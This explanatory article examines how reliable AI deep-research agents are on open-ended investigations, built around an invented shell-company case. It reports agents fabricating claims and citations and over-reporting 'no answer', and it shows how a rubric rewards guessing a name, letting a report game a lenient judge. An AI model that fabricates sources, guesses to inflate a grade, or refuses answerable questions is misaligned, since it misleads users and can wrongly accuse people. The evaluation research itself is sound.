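# How reliable are AI research agents at open-ended investigations without ground truth?

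## What AI research agents do and what it means to have no ground truth

An AI research agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) that plans an inquiry, searches the web, reads sources and writes a report with citations, over many steps and with little human supervision. Google, OpenAI and Perplexity sell such agents under the name "deep research". The survey *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen et al., 2025) distinguishes them from older systems that look up documents in a fixed routine and use them to answer. A research agent works in a loop, using what it has read so far to choose what to look for next.

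AI research agents are cheap to use. According to Google's documentation page *Gemini Deep Research agent*, a typical task takes about 80 searches and costs one to three dollars, and most tasks finish in under 20 minutes. A more thorough version runs up to about 160 searches and costs three to seven dollars. Google's suggested uses include market analysis, literature reviews and due diligence, which means checking a company or person before a deal. At these prices, people can have an agent investigate questions that nobody would have paid a human investigator to pursue.

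Many of these questions call for open-ended investigations, which have no fixed list of possible answers and no set point at which they are complete. The agent stops when it has produced something that looks finished or when time runs out (Google's limit is 60 minutes). Someone then has to decide how far to trust the report, usually without a known correct answer to compare it with.

### The loop, and where errors enter

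In an invented example, a compliance officer at a bank asks an agent who controls Tarn Quay Holdings, a shell company that has just bought a warehouse at a port. The company has no staff or trade of its own and exists to hold property for somebody. The company register lists one director, who is paid to sit on several hundred boards, and one shareholder, a second company abroad. A local news site once wrote that a property developer was behind Tarn Quay. For the bank's purposes, whoever has the final say over the company's money controls it, whatever the register shows.

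The agent begins with a plan that splits the question into smaller ones: who the directors are, who owns the foreign shareholder, who paid for the warehouse. OpenAI explains in its help page *Deep research in ChatGPT* that users can edit this plan before the search starts, which is useful because if the plan equates "controls" with "is a director of", every later step will answer the wrong question. Order matters too, since the agent can't look up the foreign shareholder's owner before it knows the shareholder's name. Shi and colleagues point out that planners that write all their sub-questions at once ignore such dependencies. Agents also miss parts of the question. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) audited six agents step by step, and the five whose plans they could see left between 4% and 28% of the users' conditions unaddressed.

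The agent then searches, and a query for "Tarn Quay" in English will miss filings in the language of the country where the shareholder is based. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of agents on 100 tasks from BrowseComp, a test made of hard-to-find facts. They found ineffective queries in 47 tasks with one model and 41 with another. With the first model, sites also blocked the agent as an unwanted robot in about one step out of twelve. If a company register blocks the agent this way, the agent can't read its records.

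Agents may read too little of a source. One model relied on short search-engine extracts without opening the page in 17 of the same 100 tasks, and the other did so in 20. An extract from the news site might name the developer as the owner, while the article's last paragraph reports that the developer has sold. Zhan and colleagues also found that agents relied mostly on what they had retrieved early and neglected later pages, even when those were more relevant.

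This makes the next step, revision, a weaker safeguard than it looks. Once the agent adopts the developer's name as its working answer, it searches for the developer and Tarn Quay together, so it finds pages that mention both. Zhan and colleagues call it propagation when a step rests on an earlier invented claim. This was rare, affecting under 2% of planned steps. But when errors did form chains, more than 57% of the errors that started them in Google's and OpenAI's agents fell in the first third of the work. An agent can also stop at this stage before it has enough evidence. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, did so in 75 of 100 tasks on a second test, XBench-DS.

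When the agent then writes its report, it may fill gaps with invented content. If it found no list of shareholders, for example, it may write that the developer "holds a majority stake through a nominee", which is plausible but appears in no source. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, classified the failures in about 1,000 reports and attributed 39% to writing, 33% to retrieval and 28% to reasoning. Fabricated content was the most common single type at 19%, while gathering too little information accounted for 16% and failed cross-checking for 9%. The agent's design matters a good deal. Yu and colleagues found unsupported synthesis in 80 of 100 reports from one system and 25 of 100 from another, though the second system strayed from the question in 51.

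Last, the agent adds citations. It may cite the news article for the sentence about the majority stake, which the article never mentions. In the audit by Zhan and colleagues, 7% to 21% of claims were supported somewhere in the agent's material but not on the cited page, and another 10% to 15% had no support at all. OpenAI offers citations so that users can verify the report, but they can't verify a claim with a wrong citation.

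These rates don't reflect what an ordinary user should expect today. Zhan and colleagues chose most of their tasks because two other agents had done badly on them, and companies have since replaced the models in all three studies with stronger ones. Errors can still enter at the same points in the process.

### Three ways to lack an answer

Ground truth is an independently established correct answer against which an evaluator can score an output. BrowseComp has ground truth because, as *LakeQA* (2026) describes, its question writers started from a known fact and added conditions until only that fact satisfied them. But the people who establish the answers can make mistakes. *FineVerify* (2026) reports an audit of 200 questions from a later version of BrowseComp that found 10 faulty ones, and some questions had several fully supported answers. Scoring also introduces errors. In *Epistemic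 Observability in Language Models* (2026), the first automatic scorer was right only 68.8% of the time, partly because it could not recognize denials such as "not a real syndrome".

Investigations lack ground truth in different ways, and the difference decides what an evaluator can do.

Some answers are unknown but easy to check once someone proposes them. A BrowseComp question might ask for a video game from 1992 that meets four odd conditions. Finding the game takes a long search, but anyone given the title can look up the conditions. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) found that one model needed about 75 tool calls (searches, in effect) to find an answer and 18 to check one. The origin of the seed numbers in US elliptic-curve cryptography standards was a puzzle of this sort until an AI model solved it in October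 2026. Sometimes checking is harder than finding. Zeng and colleagues give the example of software, where it can be fairly easy to write a program and very hard to prove it free of security holes.

Other answers will arrive later, when a court rules, a document leaks, or an event does or doesn't happen. Until then, an evaluator can judge how well the agent handled the evidence, but not whether its conclusion was right. Even then, a court ruling may answer a different question from the one the agent investigated. An acquittal means that the prosecution did not prove its case, which doesn't establish that the defendant was uninvolved.

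Some questions may never be settled. The evidence may be gone, for example because a company's owner has died and the papers were shredded. Or the question may have no precise answer, such as who controls a company that two cousins run on an understanding each would describe differently.

The question about Tarn Quay is one that may be answered later. A proposed name is hard to check because the answer depends on a private agreement that the whole structure exists to hide. A lawsuit or a leak could expose the agreement in five years, but if neither happens, the question becomes one that nobody settles. Many parts of the question are still easy to check today, such as who signed the warehouse purchase or whether the developer was a director in a given year.

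Real investigations mix the three in a similar way. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 24 real money-laundering cases and 5.05 million transfers on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger of payments. Agents start from a few clues and trace the illicit funds, and the evaluators compare the result with annotations of each case. This comparison is possible because the ledger records every transfer, but it doesn't show which person holds an account, so a complete money trail can still leave open a question like the one about Tarn Quay.

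An agent's score on the checkable parts of an investigation doesn't show that the rest is about as good. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI for investigations that use public material, warns that good benchmark results are no evidence that a system is ready for open-ended analysis. More than 20 of the reviewed papers list invented content as a main concern, but only one system built for such investigations came with a measured rate for it, which was 4%.

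### True, supported, complete and fair

Without an answer key, evaluators need to define what makes a report good. Four properties are worth separating, because each can fail while the other three hold. A report is true if things are as it describes them. It is supported if the cited pages state or imply its claims. It is complete if it contains what a competent investigator with the same access would have found. It is fair if it treats the people in it as the evidence warrants, which means distinguishing suspicions from findings, including their side, and leaving out private matters irrelevant to the question.

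Suppose the developer secretly sold Tarn Quay to a relative last year and every available record still names the developer as the owner. A report that cites those records accurately, covers all of them and includes the developer's published denial is supported, complete and fair, but false. In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether evaluation tools detect this. They wrote 15 pairs of claims, one true and one false, each with a matching citation, and gradually replaced the true claims with the false ones. The citation score from DeepResearch Bench, a widely used set of research tasks, did not change, while a score based on evidence beyond the report's own citations fell steadily.

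Now suppose the developer does control the company, and the report names the developer but cites the register page, which lists only the professional director. The claim is true, but the cited page doesn't support it, so the reader has no way to know that it's true.

The report would fail only on completeness if it got the developer right, with good sources, but omitted a lender whose contract allows it to block any sale of the warehouse. The bank would still misjudge who has power over the asset, even though everything in the report was correct. Old information leaves similar gaps. Ben Avraham and colleagues took 20 fast-changing questions and compared reports with current knowledge against reports limited to what was known in January 2025 and January 2024. Their coverage score dropped from 79 with current knowledge to 45 for the January 2025 reports and 22 for the January 2024 reports.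 The comprehensiveness score from DeepResearch Bench stayed at 50 for the January 2025 reports, because a report can meet its criteria by covering a topic with outdated facts.

A report can be unfair even if it answers the question correctly and fully, with accurate citations. For example, it might add the professional director's home address and an old bankruptcy, which are both true and sourced but don't help the bank. Evaluators of research agents mostly leave out fairness. Yu and colleagues define report quality by grounding in sources, consistency across them and completeness. Ben Avraham and colleagues sort existing measures under presentation, task compliance, analytical depth and source quality. A report could do well on all of these and still mistreat somebody.

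### Counting right names, wrong names and silence

An evaluator who knows the answers and hides them from the agent can count results, and the choice of what to count matters. For example, two agents might each investigate the same 100 shell companies. The public record is good enough to identify who controls 60 of them. For the other 40 it is not, and the right response is to name nobody.

| Result | Agent A | Agent B |
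|---|---|---|
| Record sufficient, right name | 50 | 32 |
| Record sufficient, wrong name | 10 | 2 |
| Record sufficient, no name | 0 | 26 |
| Record insufficient, wrong name | 20 | 2 |
| Record insufficient, no name | 20 | 38 |

*Precision* is the share of an agent's answers that are correct. Agent A gave 80 names and got 50 right (62.5%), while Agent B gave 36 and got 32 right (89%). *Recall* is the share of all the correct answers that the agent finds. Agent A found 50 of 60 (83%) and Agent B found 32 of 60 (53%). *Abstention* means declining to name anyone because the evidence is too weak. Agent B abstained 64 times and was right to do so in 38 of them. *Calibration* is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If both agents said they were 90% sure of every name, Agent B would be close to calibrated and Agent A would be badly overconfident.

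Both agents handled 70 of the 100 cases correctly, an accuracy of 70%, but Agent A named the wrong person 30 times and Agent B four times.

A missed finding mostly leaves things as they were, and another investigator can try again. A wrong accusation harms a person who took no part in the inquiry, spreads to places a correction may never reach, and draws attention away from whoever really controls the company. Suppose one wrong name does *k* times as much harm as one missed finding. Agent A gave 30 wrong names and missed 10 of the 60 controllers, while Agent B gave 4 wrong names and missed 28, so the totals are 30*k* + 10 and 4*k* + 28. Agent B does less harm when *k* exceeds about 0.7, and at *k* = 10 the totals are 310 and 68. The right value of *k* depends on the use. It may be low for a private list of leads that a human will check, and a bank that misses a criminal owner also does real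 damage. For anything published about a named person, it is hard to see how *k* could be small.

An average score can also hide an agent's tendency to report too often that no answer exists. Zhan and colleagues tested six agents on 25 questions with an answer and 25 altered to have none. They ran each question twice and gave credit if either run was right. An open-source agent from Salesforce had the best overall score, 40%, even though it got none of the answerable questions right. It reported no answer to 80% of all the questions and scored 80% on the impossible ones, so its refusals hardly depended on whether an answer existed. OpenAI's agent ranked lower, with 28% on both the answerable and the impossible questions.

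## Grading reports with rubrics and model judges

Evaluators who don't know the right answer can still check whether a report does what a good report should do. They use a *rubric*, a list of criteria, often weighted, such as "explains who owns the foreign shareholder". A *model judge*, a language model that grades another model's output, then reads the report and decides how well it meets each criterion. People could grade the reports too, but one test can involve hundreds of reports of several thousand words each, so most evaluators use models.

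### DeepResearch Bench

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) started from 96,147 questions people had typed into a chatbot with web search. A language model picked out the 44,019 that needed real research and sorted them by subject. Experts with a doctorate or more than five years' experience then wrote 100 tasks across 22 fields in roughly the same subject proportions, half in English and half in Chinese.

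Each report gets two scores. The first, RACE, measures the quality of the report as a piece of research writing, in four steps:

1. The judge reads the task and decides how much weight to give to comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. It does this several times and the evaluators average the results.
2. Under each of these headings, the judge writes criteria specific to the task, with weights that add up to one.
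3. The judge reads the report next to a reference report on the same task and gives both of them points on every criterion.
4. A program multiplies the points by the criterion weights and the heading weights and adds them up. This gives a total *S* for each report, and the final score compares the two:

RACE = 100 × *S*(report) / (*S*(report) + *S*(reference))

A report as good as the reference scores 50. If the reference totals 8, a report that totals 9 scores 52.9 and one that totals 6 scores 42.9, so a gap of a few points can reflect a large difference in the judge's marks. Du and colleagues score reports against a reference because judges that see one report at a time tend to give every report high marks.

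Google's research agent wrote the reference reports in April 2025, so they can contain mistakes, and a report that repeats one does not lose points for it in the comparison. The evaluators clean up the citations before the judge reads a report, because long citations interfere with the scoring.

The second score, FACT, evaluates a report's citations. A model extracts each statement with a web address and merges duplicates. A program downloads the text of the cited page, and a model decides whether it supports the statement. *Citation accuracy* is the share of statements judged to be supported, which ranged from 78% to 90% for four commercial agents in 2025. *Effective citations* is the average number of supported statements per report. Statements without a citation affect neither measure.

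To test whether RACE matches human opinion, Du and colleagues had three experts score four agents' reports on each of the 50 Chinese tasks. RACE preferred the same report as the experts in 71.3% of paired comparisons, compared with 58.9% for a plain instruction to score the report. The experts agreed with one another in 68.4%. RACE therefore predicts an expert's preference about as well as another expert would, but experts often disagree. On 13 of the 50 tasks, their scores diverged so much that Du and colleagues left those tasks out of part of the analysis. The experts also judged each report's overall quality, which is different from checking whether its claims are true.

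### Criteria that people write

In RACE, models write the criteria and the reference and do the grading. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *ResearchRubrics* that this is circular. People wrote all 101 questions and 2,593 criteria in their own test, which took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per question. One person drafted each question and its criteria, a second returned them for revision until satisfied, and a third made final changes. Sharma and colleagues call these people experts, meaning that they had a strong science or engineering background and were good at designing tasks. They knew the subjects they worked on but weren't necessarily specialists in them.

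Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5. Weights of 4 and 5 mark what a report must have, lower ones mark what would be nice, and negative ones mark faults. For a question about whether social media does more good than harm, covering at least five areas of society earns 5 points, and sweeping claims about mental health without citations cost 4. The judge gives each criterion a value *m* of 1 if the report fully meets it, 0.5 if partly and 0 if not. With *w* for the weight, the score is:

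score = (sum of *w* × *m* over all criteria) / (sum of the positive *w*)

When Sharma and colleagues ran the test in late 2025, Google's agent scored 67.7%, OpenAI's 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. Most of the agents' failures were in addressing what the question implied but didn't ask for, and in connecting information from different sources.

DeepResearch Bench II, a successor to the first test, takes its criteria from investigative articles by experts. According to *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026), it has 132 tasks and 9,430 yes-or-no criteria. A model extracted the criteria and people revised them, with more than 400 hours of expert review. A report passes a criterion only if it contains the required fact or inference, and any numbers must match. Because an agent could find the original article and copy it, a criterion scores −1 if the sentence that meets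 it cites that article.

Other tests use less human labour. For *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues), people and AI refined the questions together. Models drafted the checklists and people verified them, according to Ben Avraham and colleagues. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process. Its software builds trees of related facts from Wikipedia and turns each relation into a criterion, which gives 44,102 criteria for 144 tasks. The score combines how many main branches of the subject a report covers with how far it follows each one. *DEER* (2025), a test of expert-style reports, compares earlier tests and finds that they grade much the same things: coverage, depth, presentation and citation accuracy. One of them, RigorousBench, also checks whether a report cites pages from a list of trusted sources.

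### Scores in 2026

The LongCat team at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, compared its own agent with three commercial ones in September 2026. The table lists the judge for each test.

| Agent and model | DeepResearch Bench, RACE (judge: GPT-5.5) | DeepResearch Bench II (judge: GPT-5.5) | ResearchRubrics (judge: Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, with Gemini 3.7 Flash | 50.21 | 46.72 | 64.92 |
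| ChatGPT, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.95 | 47.16 | 74.21 |
| Claude, with Claude Opus 5 | 53.43 | 48.18 | 72.91 |
| LongCat | 55.25 | 51.35 | 79.83 |

LongCat leads on all three tests, though it beats ChatGPT by only 0.30 points on the first. The team doesn't claim the differences are statistically significant. Some agents did not have a scored report for every task, and Claude's ResearchRubrics score comes from an outside source that the team could not check.

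Changing the judge can move scores by more than 0.30 points. *DeepResearch Bench* switched its judge from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.5 in May 2026 because Google was retiring the older model, according to the benchmark's project page. GPT-5.5 agreed with the human experts in 73.0% of comparisons. With the old judge, in June 2025, Google's agent scored 48.88 and OpenAI's 46.98. On the official September 2026 leaderboard, which uses the new judge, they scored 49.98 and 47.84. Perplexity's and xAI's agents also gained about a point, so the order stayed the same. The highest score on that leaderboard was 55.99.

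The ResearchRubrics scores need a similar correction. The LongCat team used yes-or-no verdicts, without partial credit. On that basis, Google's agent scored 61.5% in late 2025 and OpenAI's scored 59.7%. The newer agents have improved on those figures, OpenAI's by a wide margin.

On DeepResearch Bench II, the four agents met 81% to 87% of the criteria for presentation but only 42% to 46% of those for recalling information. A report can therefore be well presented while missing more than half of the facts in the experts' articles.

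Scores from different tests aren't on the same scale. On DRBench Pro, the best of 16 agents covered 57.04% of the material in October 2026. *DRACO* (2026), a test with expert rubrics and tasks from actual use, produces much higher scores. Steel.dev, which tallies published results, lists Claude Mythos 5 at 86.4%. Anthropic ran that test itself, with an older Claude model as the judge.

### From a high score to a reliable investigation

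Suppose the compliance officer from the Tarn Quay example has to choose an agent and sees that one of them scores 80% on a respected rubric. The officer might reason as follows:

1. Experts can list in advance what a good report has to contain.
2. The judge can tell whether a report contains it, and notices when something is wrong.
3. The weighted total is a fair summary, so good coverage can make up for a false claim.
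4. A report with a high score is therefore a reliable investigation.

**Listing the criteria in advance** works well for subjects that people have already studied. One task in DeepResearch Bench II asks for a review of theories of investment, and an expert knows which theories belong in it. LongCat's report left out Treynor, a standard name in the field, so it failed a criterion. Criteria are harder to list for an investigation because the most important fact may be one that nobody knows yet. The criteria in DeepResearch Bench II exist because somebody had already done the investigation and published it, and those in DRBench Pro exist because Wikipedia covers the subject. Nobody has written up Tarn Quay, so an expert could require the report to trace the foreign shareholder but not to mention a sale that the expert has never heard of.

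*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) measures how much it helps to collect evidence before writing a rubric. The researchers copied 750 reports and replaced three to five facts in each copy, such as names and dates, with plausible false ones. They then scored both versions with two rubrics, one built from collected evidence and one written from the question alone. The evidence-based rubric failed to score the original higher in 46 pairs (6%), and the question-only rubric failed in 99 (13%).

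These results are better than a sceptic might expect, even for the rubric written from the question alone. But the comparison was easy, because every false report had several errors and was paired with a correct version, so even a tiny difference in score counted as success. Someone grading a single report on Tarn Quay would have no correct version to compare it with, and would need to recognise that its score was too low.

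Model judges make mistakes even when the criteria are good. Sharma and colleagues compared three model judges with nine human experts on 303 reports. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 when the judge and the humans agree completely. Scores were between 0.72 and 0.76 for yes-or-no verdicts and between 0.53 and 0.57 with partial credit. Including short examples in the criteria raised agreement slightly. When a model rewrote the criteria to make them more detailed, agreement on yes-or-no verdicts fell to between 0.51 and 0.56, so tests that use model-written criteria may be less reliable.

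*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) sorts judges' mistakes by cause. In 63.5% of them, the judge relied on features of the report unrelated to the rubric. In 7.7%, it mistook length, headings and formatting for good content. In another 7.7%, it marked a true fact as invented because the fact was outside its knowledge. This is a particular problem for investigations, where a good agent should find information that is new to the judge. In examples from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), one judge passed a table that lacked the required fields, and another failed a correct answer for not describing a search filter as "necessary", which the criterion did not ask for.

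Ben Avraham and colleagues tested graders by deliberately damaging reports. When they replaced true claims with false ones, the score from DREAM, their own grading system, fell, but the FACT citation score didn't change. FACT couldn't detect the errors because it checks claims only against the cited pages, and every false claim had a citation that supported it. The experiment shows that citation checks can't detect this kind of error, but not how often it occurs in real reports.

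Ben Avraham and colleagues also tested whether graders detect bad reasoning. For ten complex questions, they produced a sound report and an equally fluent one with circular arguments and unsupported claims. RACE scores dropped by only about 9% on average for the flawed reports, and several of these scored higher than the sound versions. DREAM's reasoning score dropped by about 40%. Ten questions is a small sample, and the team built both the flawed reports and the grader that did best. Still, a grader that sometimes scores the flawed version higher is a poor guide to which conclusions to trust.

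Some errors leave no trace in the report. Yu and colleagues describe agents that find conflicting sources and go with whichever appeared first or most prominently, without trying to settle the conflict. If an agent read that the developer had sold Tarn Quay but left this out of its report, a judge that reads only the report can't detect the omission.

**Letting coverage offset a false claim.** Adding up points makes sense for a product review, where a missing price matters less if the rest is thorough, but in an investigation into who controls a company, the claim about control matters more than the rest of the report. Adding up points also favors long reports, which have more chances to meet each criterion. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* that Perplexity's agent covered the most criteria partly because its reports were about twice as long as the others'.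 Longer reports also contain more claims that could be false, and a coverage score doesn't reflect this. *RubricAtlas* (2026) scores whether a report carried out the analyses that experts usually perform, and leaves the validity of the arguments out of the total because the rules for judging it need more testing.

### A high score for the wrong owner

In the Tarn Quay example, suppose the agent misses the sale reported in the last paragraph of the local news article and concludes that the developer is in control. An expert who doesn't know the answer might write the rubric below, with weights on the same scale as ResearchRubrics. The last three columns show the points for the agent's report if the judge misses the error, for the same report if the judge catches it, and for a more careful report that names nobody.

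| Criterion | Weight | Wrong name, error missed | Wrong name, error caught | No name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the registered director is a professional | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Identifies the foreign shareholder | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Distinguishes legal ownership from control of the money | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Names who is in control, with reasons | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Traces who paid for the warehouse | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
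| Includes the developer's published denial | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gives a source for each finding | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Opens with a clear summary | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Makes a claim that its own source contradicts | −5 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| **Total, out of 30** | | **28 (93%)** | **23 (77%)** | **23 (77%)** |

The report with the wrong name scores 93%, far above the best average in ResearchRubrics. It deserves most of those points, because it does explain the director's role and identify the shareholder. If the judge opens the article and catches the error, the report still scores 77%, the same as the report that names nobody. A strict judge might also remove the five points for naming who is in control, which would lower the score to 60%.

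To score high on this rubric, an agent should therefore always name somebody. If it names the wrong person and the judge catches the error, it ties with the careful report, or falls 17 points behind if the judge is strict. If the judge misses the error, it comes out 16 points ahead, with the same 93% it would get for a correct guess.

The rubric also gives a false accusation the same weight as a missed finding. Naming nobody scores five points less than a correct name, and a wrong name that the judge catches carries a five-point penalty. If a wrong name does ten times as much harm as a missed finding, the penalty would have to be 50 points, but ResearchRubrics allows at most five for any one criterion.

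### Penalties, searching judges and expert review

Defenders of rubrics can answer that these faults come from a badly designed rubric and a judge with too little information, and that both can improve.

One improvement would be to fail any report that accuses somebody on evidence that doesn't support the accusation, whatever the report's other merits. Broad coverage could then no longer make up for an unsupported accusation, but the judge would still have to notice it. The size of a penalty also depends on the grading scale. In the example that Sharma and colleagues use to explain their method, a report partly commits a fault with a weight of −4. It loses two points if the judge can give partial credit and nothing if the judge has to answer yes or no, because "partly" then counts as "no". Yes-or-no grading nevertheless agrees better with human graders.

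Evaluators can also plant the errors they want to look for. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) builds "cognitive traps" into its tasks and adds separate verifiers to the expert rubric. A consultant with more than 15 years of experience vetted them. With planted errors, graders know where to look, but only for mistakes someone anticipated.

A second improvement is to let the judge search. In DREAM, an agent researches the topic before the report is graded and turns the key facts into yes-or-no questions. For a task on the legal status of TikTok in the United States, one was whether the report gave the current deadline of 23 January 2026. Human raters scored these questions at 0.92 out of 1 on average when the agent could search, and at 0.79 when a plain model wrote them. DREAM later takes claims from the report, ignores the citations and searches for evidence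 with neutrally worded queries.

A judge that can search would have a good chance of finding the last paragraph of the article about Tarn Quay. If the developer had sold the company in secret, the judge would do no better than the agent, since both would find the same outdated records. Ben Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that a searching judge is subject to the biases of its search tools, costs more and takes longer. Some evaluators therefore limit the searching. In *CompareDR* (2026), the judge may ask for one narrow fact check per criterion, and only if the result could change the score. The judge's instructions say that such a check doesn't certify the whole report.

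The third improvement is to have an expert read the report and its sources. An expert can ask questions that no rubric contains, such as why a developer who supposedly controls the company has stopped appearing in its filings. But experts disagree about which of two reports is better almost a third of the time, so they have to check the decisive claims one by one instead of relying on a general impression. This is expensive compared with a report that costs a few dollars, so it makes most sense for claims that could harm somebody.

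Asking an agent to correct a mistake in its report can damage the rest of the report. Chen and colleagues had five agents write reports, then gave them feedback that pointed out a missing piece of content, asked for a change of format, or only told the agent to reflect and revise. The agents made more than 90% of the requested changes, but they also damaged between 16% and 28% of the content that had previously met the criteria, depending on the agent. They did the most damage after requests about content, but even after requests about format, which shouldn't affect the substance, they damaged 21% on average.

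Revision also made citations worse. When told only to reflect and revise, Perplexity's agent returned a report without any citations 68% of the time. Over four rounds, agents also undid their earlier corrections. Perplexity's agent met 90% of the feedback points after its first revision, but its fourth version met only 66% of all the points raised by then. Having a separate model make the revisions cut the damage from content requests from 30% to 11% for OpenAI's agent, but citation quality still declined.

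Chen and colleagues used models that are small by the standards of late 2026, and better-designed systems may do less damage. LongCat has one editor that reads the whole draft and others that change only their own sections. The LongCat team tested an improved version of this editing on a subset of tasks. The first round slightly lowered the scores on both DeepResearch Bench II and ResearchRubrics. After three rounds, the DeepResearch Bench II score had risen from 55.87 before editing to 58.38, and the ResearchRubrics score was almost unchanged. An average can stay level while some passages improve and others get worse. A reviewer who had approved the section on Tarn Quay's shareholder would therefore still need to read it again after the agent corrected the section on the developer.

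## Whether cited sources exist and support the claims

Someone who doesn't know whether a report's conclusion is right can still check its citations, without an answer key or expert rubric. A program can do part of the work in seconds. Checking citations matters a good deal in investigations, because a claim that somebody secretly controls a company is only as credible as the documents that support it.

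Suppose the report on Tarn Quay states that the developer paid for the warehouse, and cites a web page. The citation can fail in four ways.

| Failure | What the compliance officer finds | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The page never existed | An error message, and no copy in any web archive | Request the page, then search an archive |
| The page has gone offline | The same error message, but an archive has an old copy | Request the page, then search an archive |
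| The page is off topic | An article about warehouse rents in another port | A person or a model judge compares the subject of the page with the claim |
| The page is on topic but doesn't support the claim | An article about the sale that doesn't mention who paid | A person or a model judge looks for the specific claim in the text |

The officer sees the same error message whether a page never existed or has gone offline, but should draw different conclusions. In the first case the agent made the source up, while in the second the page may have contained exactly what the report claims. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citations by models with web search, describes a citation to a government science site that had since shut down. The citation would have earned the highest mark for source quality if the site had still been running.

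The fourth failure is the hardest to notice because the cited page opens and looks right. The solar company Wolf River Electric alleged this kind of failure when it sued Google over an AI-generated answer.

Some citations give only a title and authors, with no web address, so software has to look them up in databases. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five such tools on documents with invented references. The tools gave useful warnings but sometimes misread a reference or lacked the database that would have contained it. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of such tools, the machine-learning conference ICLR used an automated checker in 2026 and reported a significant rate of false alarms. The tools are even more likely to miss a real source in an investigation, because many court filings and local records aren't in any scholarly database.

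Human readers sometimes miss invented references. *HALLMARK* cites an audit that found them in 53 of the 4,841 papers that NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, accepted in 2025. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that 2025 papers in four large collections contain more than 146,932 invented references. It describes real references that don't support the claim as more common and harder to detect.

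### Links to pages that never existed

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, measured the first two failures. Their software requested each cited address. If the request failed, it searched for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They called a failed address *stale* if the archive had a copy, *hallucinated* if it had none, and *non-resolving* in either case.

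Rao and colleagues used two sets of addresses. The first came from ten models' reports on the DeepResearch Bench tasks. Two of the models were deep research agents, from Google and OpenAI, and eight were "search-augmented" models, which search and answer in a single step. The paper lists 53,090 addresses in this set, but its counts for the ten models add up to 23,269. The larger number probably includes addresses from other models' reports, which they had but left out of the analysis. The second set had 168,021 addresses from three models' answers to questions written by experts in 32 fields.

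In the first set, 5% to 18% of web addresses did not resolve, depending on the model, and 3% to 13% were hallucinated. In the second set, 8.2% did not resolve overall, ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5's highest rate was 17.4%, in healthcare. But Rao and colleagues took the second set from the models' search tool records rather than the text of their answers, so dead links in that set may reflect outdated search indexes more than invention by the models.

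The two deep research agents together hallucinated 10.7% of the URLs they cited, compared with 4.8% for the eight search-augmented models. Most of the agents' 15,430 URLs came from Google's agent, which supplied 11,309 and hallucinated 13.3% of its own. OpenAI's agent hallucinated only 3.5%, less than the search-augmented models' average, so the combined rate doesn't show that deep research agents in general invent more sources.

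Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent that works in many steps may blend the addresses of pages it has read into a plausible new one. OpenAI's agent might avoid this by citing only pages it has visited, but the companies don't publish enough about their designs to test the idea. About 65% of the OpenAI agent's dead links had a copy in the archive, which suggests that it had found real pages through an old index. None of the dead links from four smaller OpenAI models had an archived copy, though there were only about 110 of them.

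### What a missing archive copy proves

The Wayback Machine hasn't saved every page. It may have missed a small local news site, or a register page that the site generates for each search. If such a page disappears, the method counts it as hallucinated even though it existed.

Rao and colleagues nevertheless call their rates conservative lower bounds, mainly because they didn't count pages that refused access to robots as dead, although some may have been. But they also acknowledge that gaps in the archive make them count too many addresses as hallucinated. Their follow-up check also suggests overcounting. The main analysis had counted connection errors as non-resolving, but when they used a real browser to open 65 addresses that had given such errors, 52% were working or merely blocked.

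A later study, *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026), makes it possible to estimate the size of the problem. It examined 171,264 conversations donated by 613 chatbot users. The researchers used a stricter version of the same method, counting an address as dead only if it returned an explicit "not found" error. They also knew which addresses the chatbot's own search had returned.

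ChatGPT cited 159,580 addresses from its search results, and the method classified 2.00% of them as hallucinated. A search engine normally returns pages it has visited, so almost all of these pages must once have existed. ChatGPT could have invented any of the 8,930 addresses that did not come from its search results, but the method flagged only 0.97% of them. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited 6,790 addresses, all from its search results, and the method still flagged 121.

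The method therefore seems to wrongly flag up to about 2% of real addresses, and possibly more in the broader version that Rao and colleagues used. A measured rate of 3% could consist largely of real pages missing from the archive. False alarms on that scale can't account for the 13.3% rate measured for Google's agent.

Link checkers can also make the opposite error and accept an invented address as a working link. They rely on the code "200 OK", which a server normally sends when a page loads, but some websites also send it when the page doesn't exist. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, requested random addresses that could not exist, and 13.1% of the sites that replied sent "200 OK". Some of these sites showed their home page.

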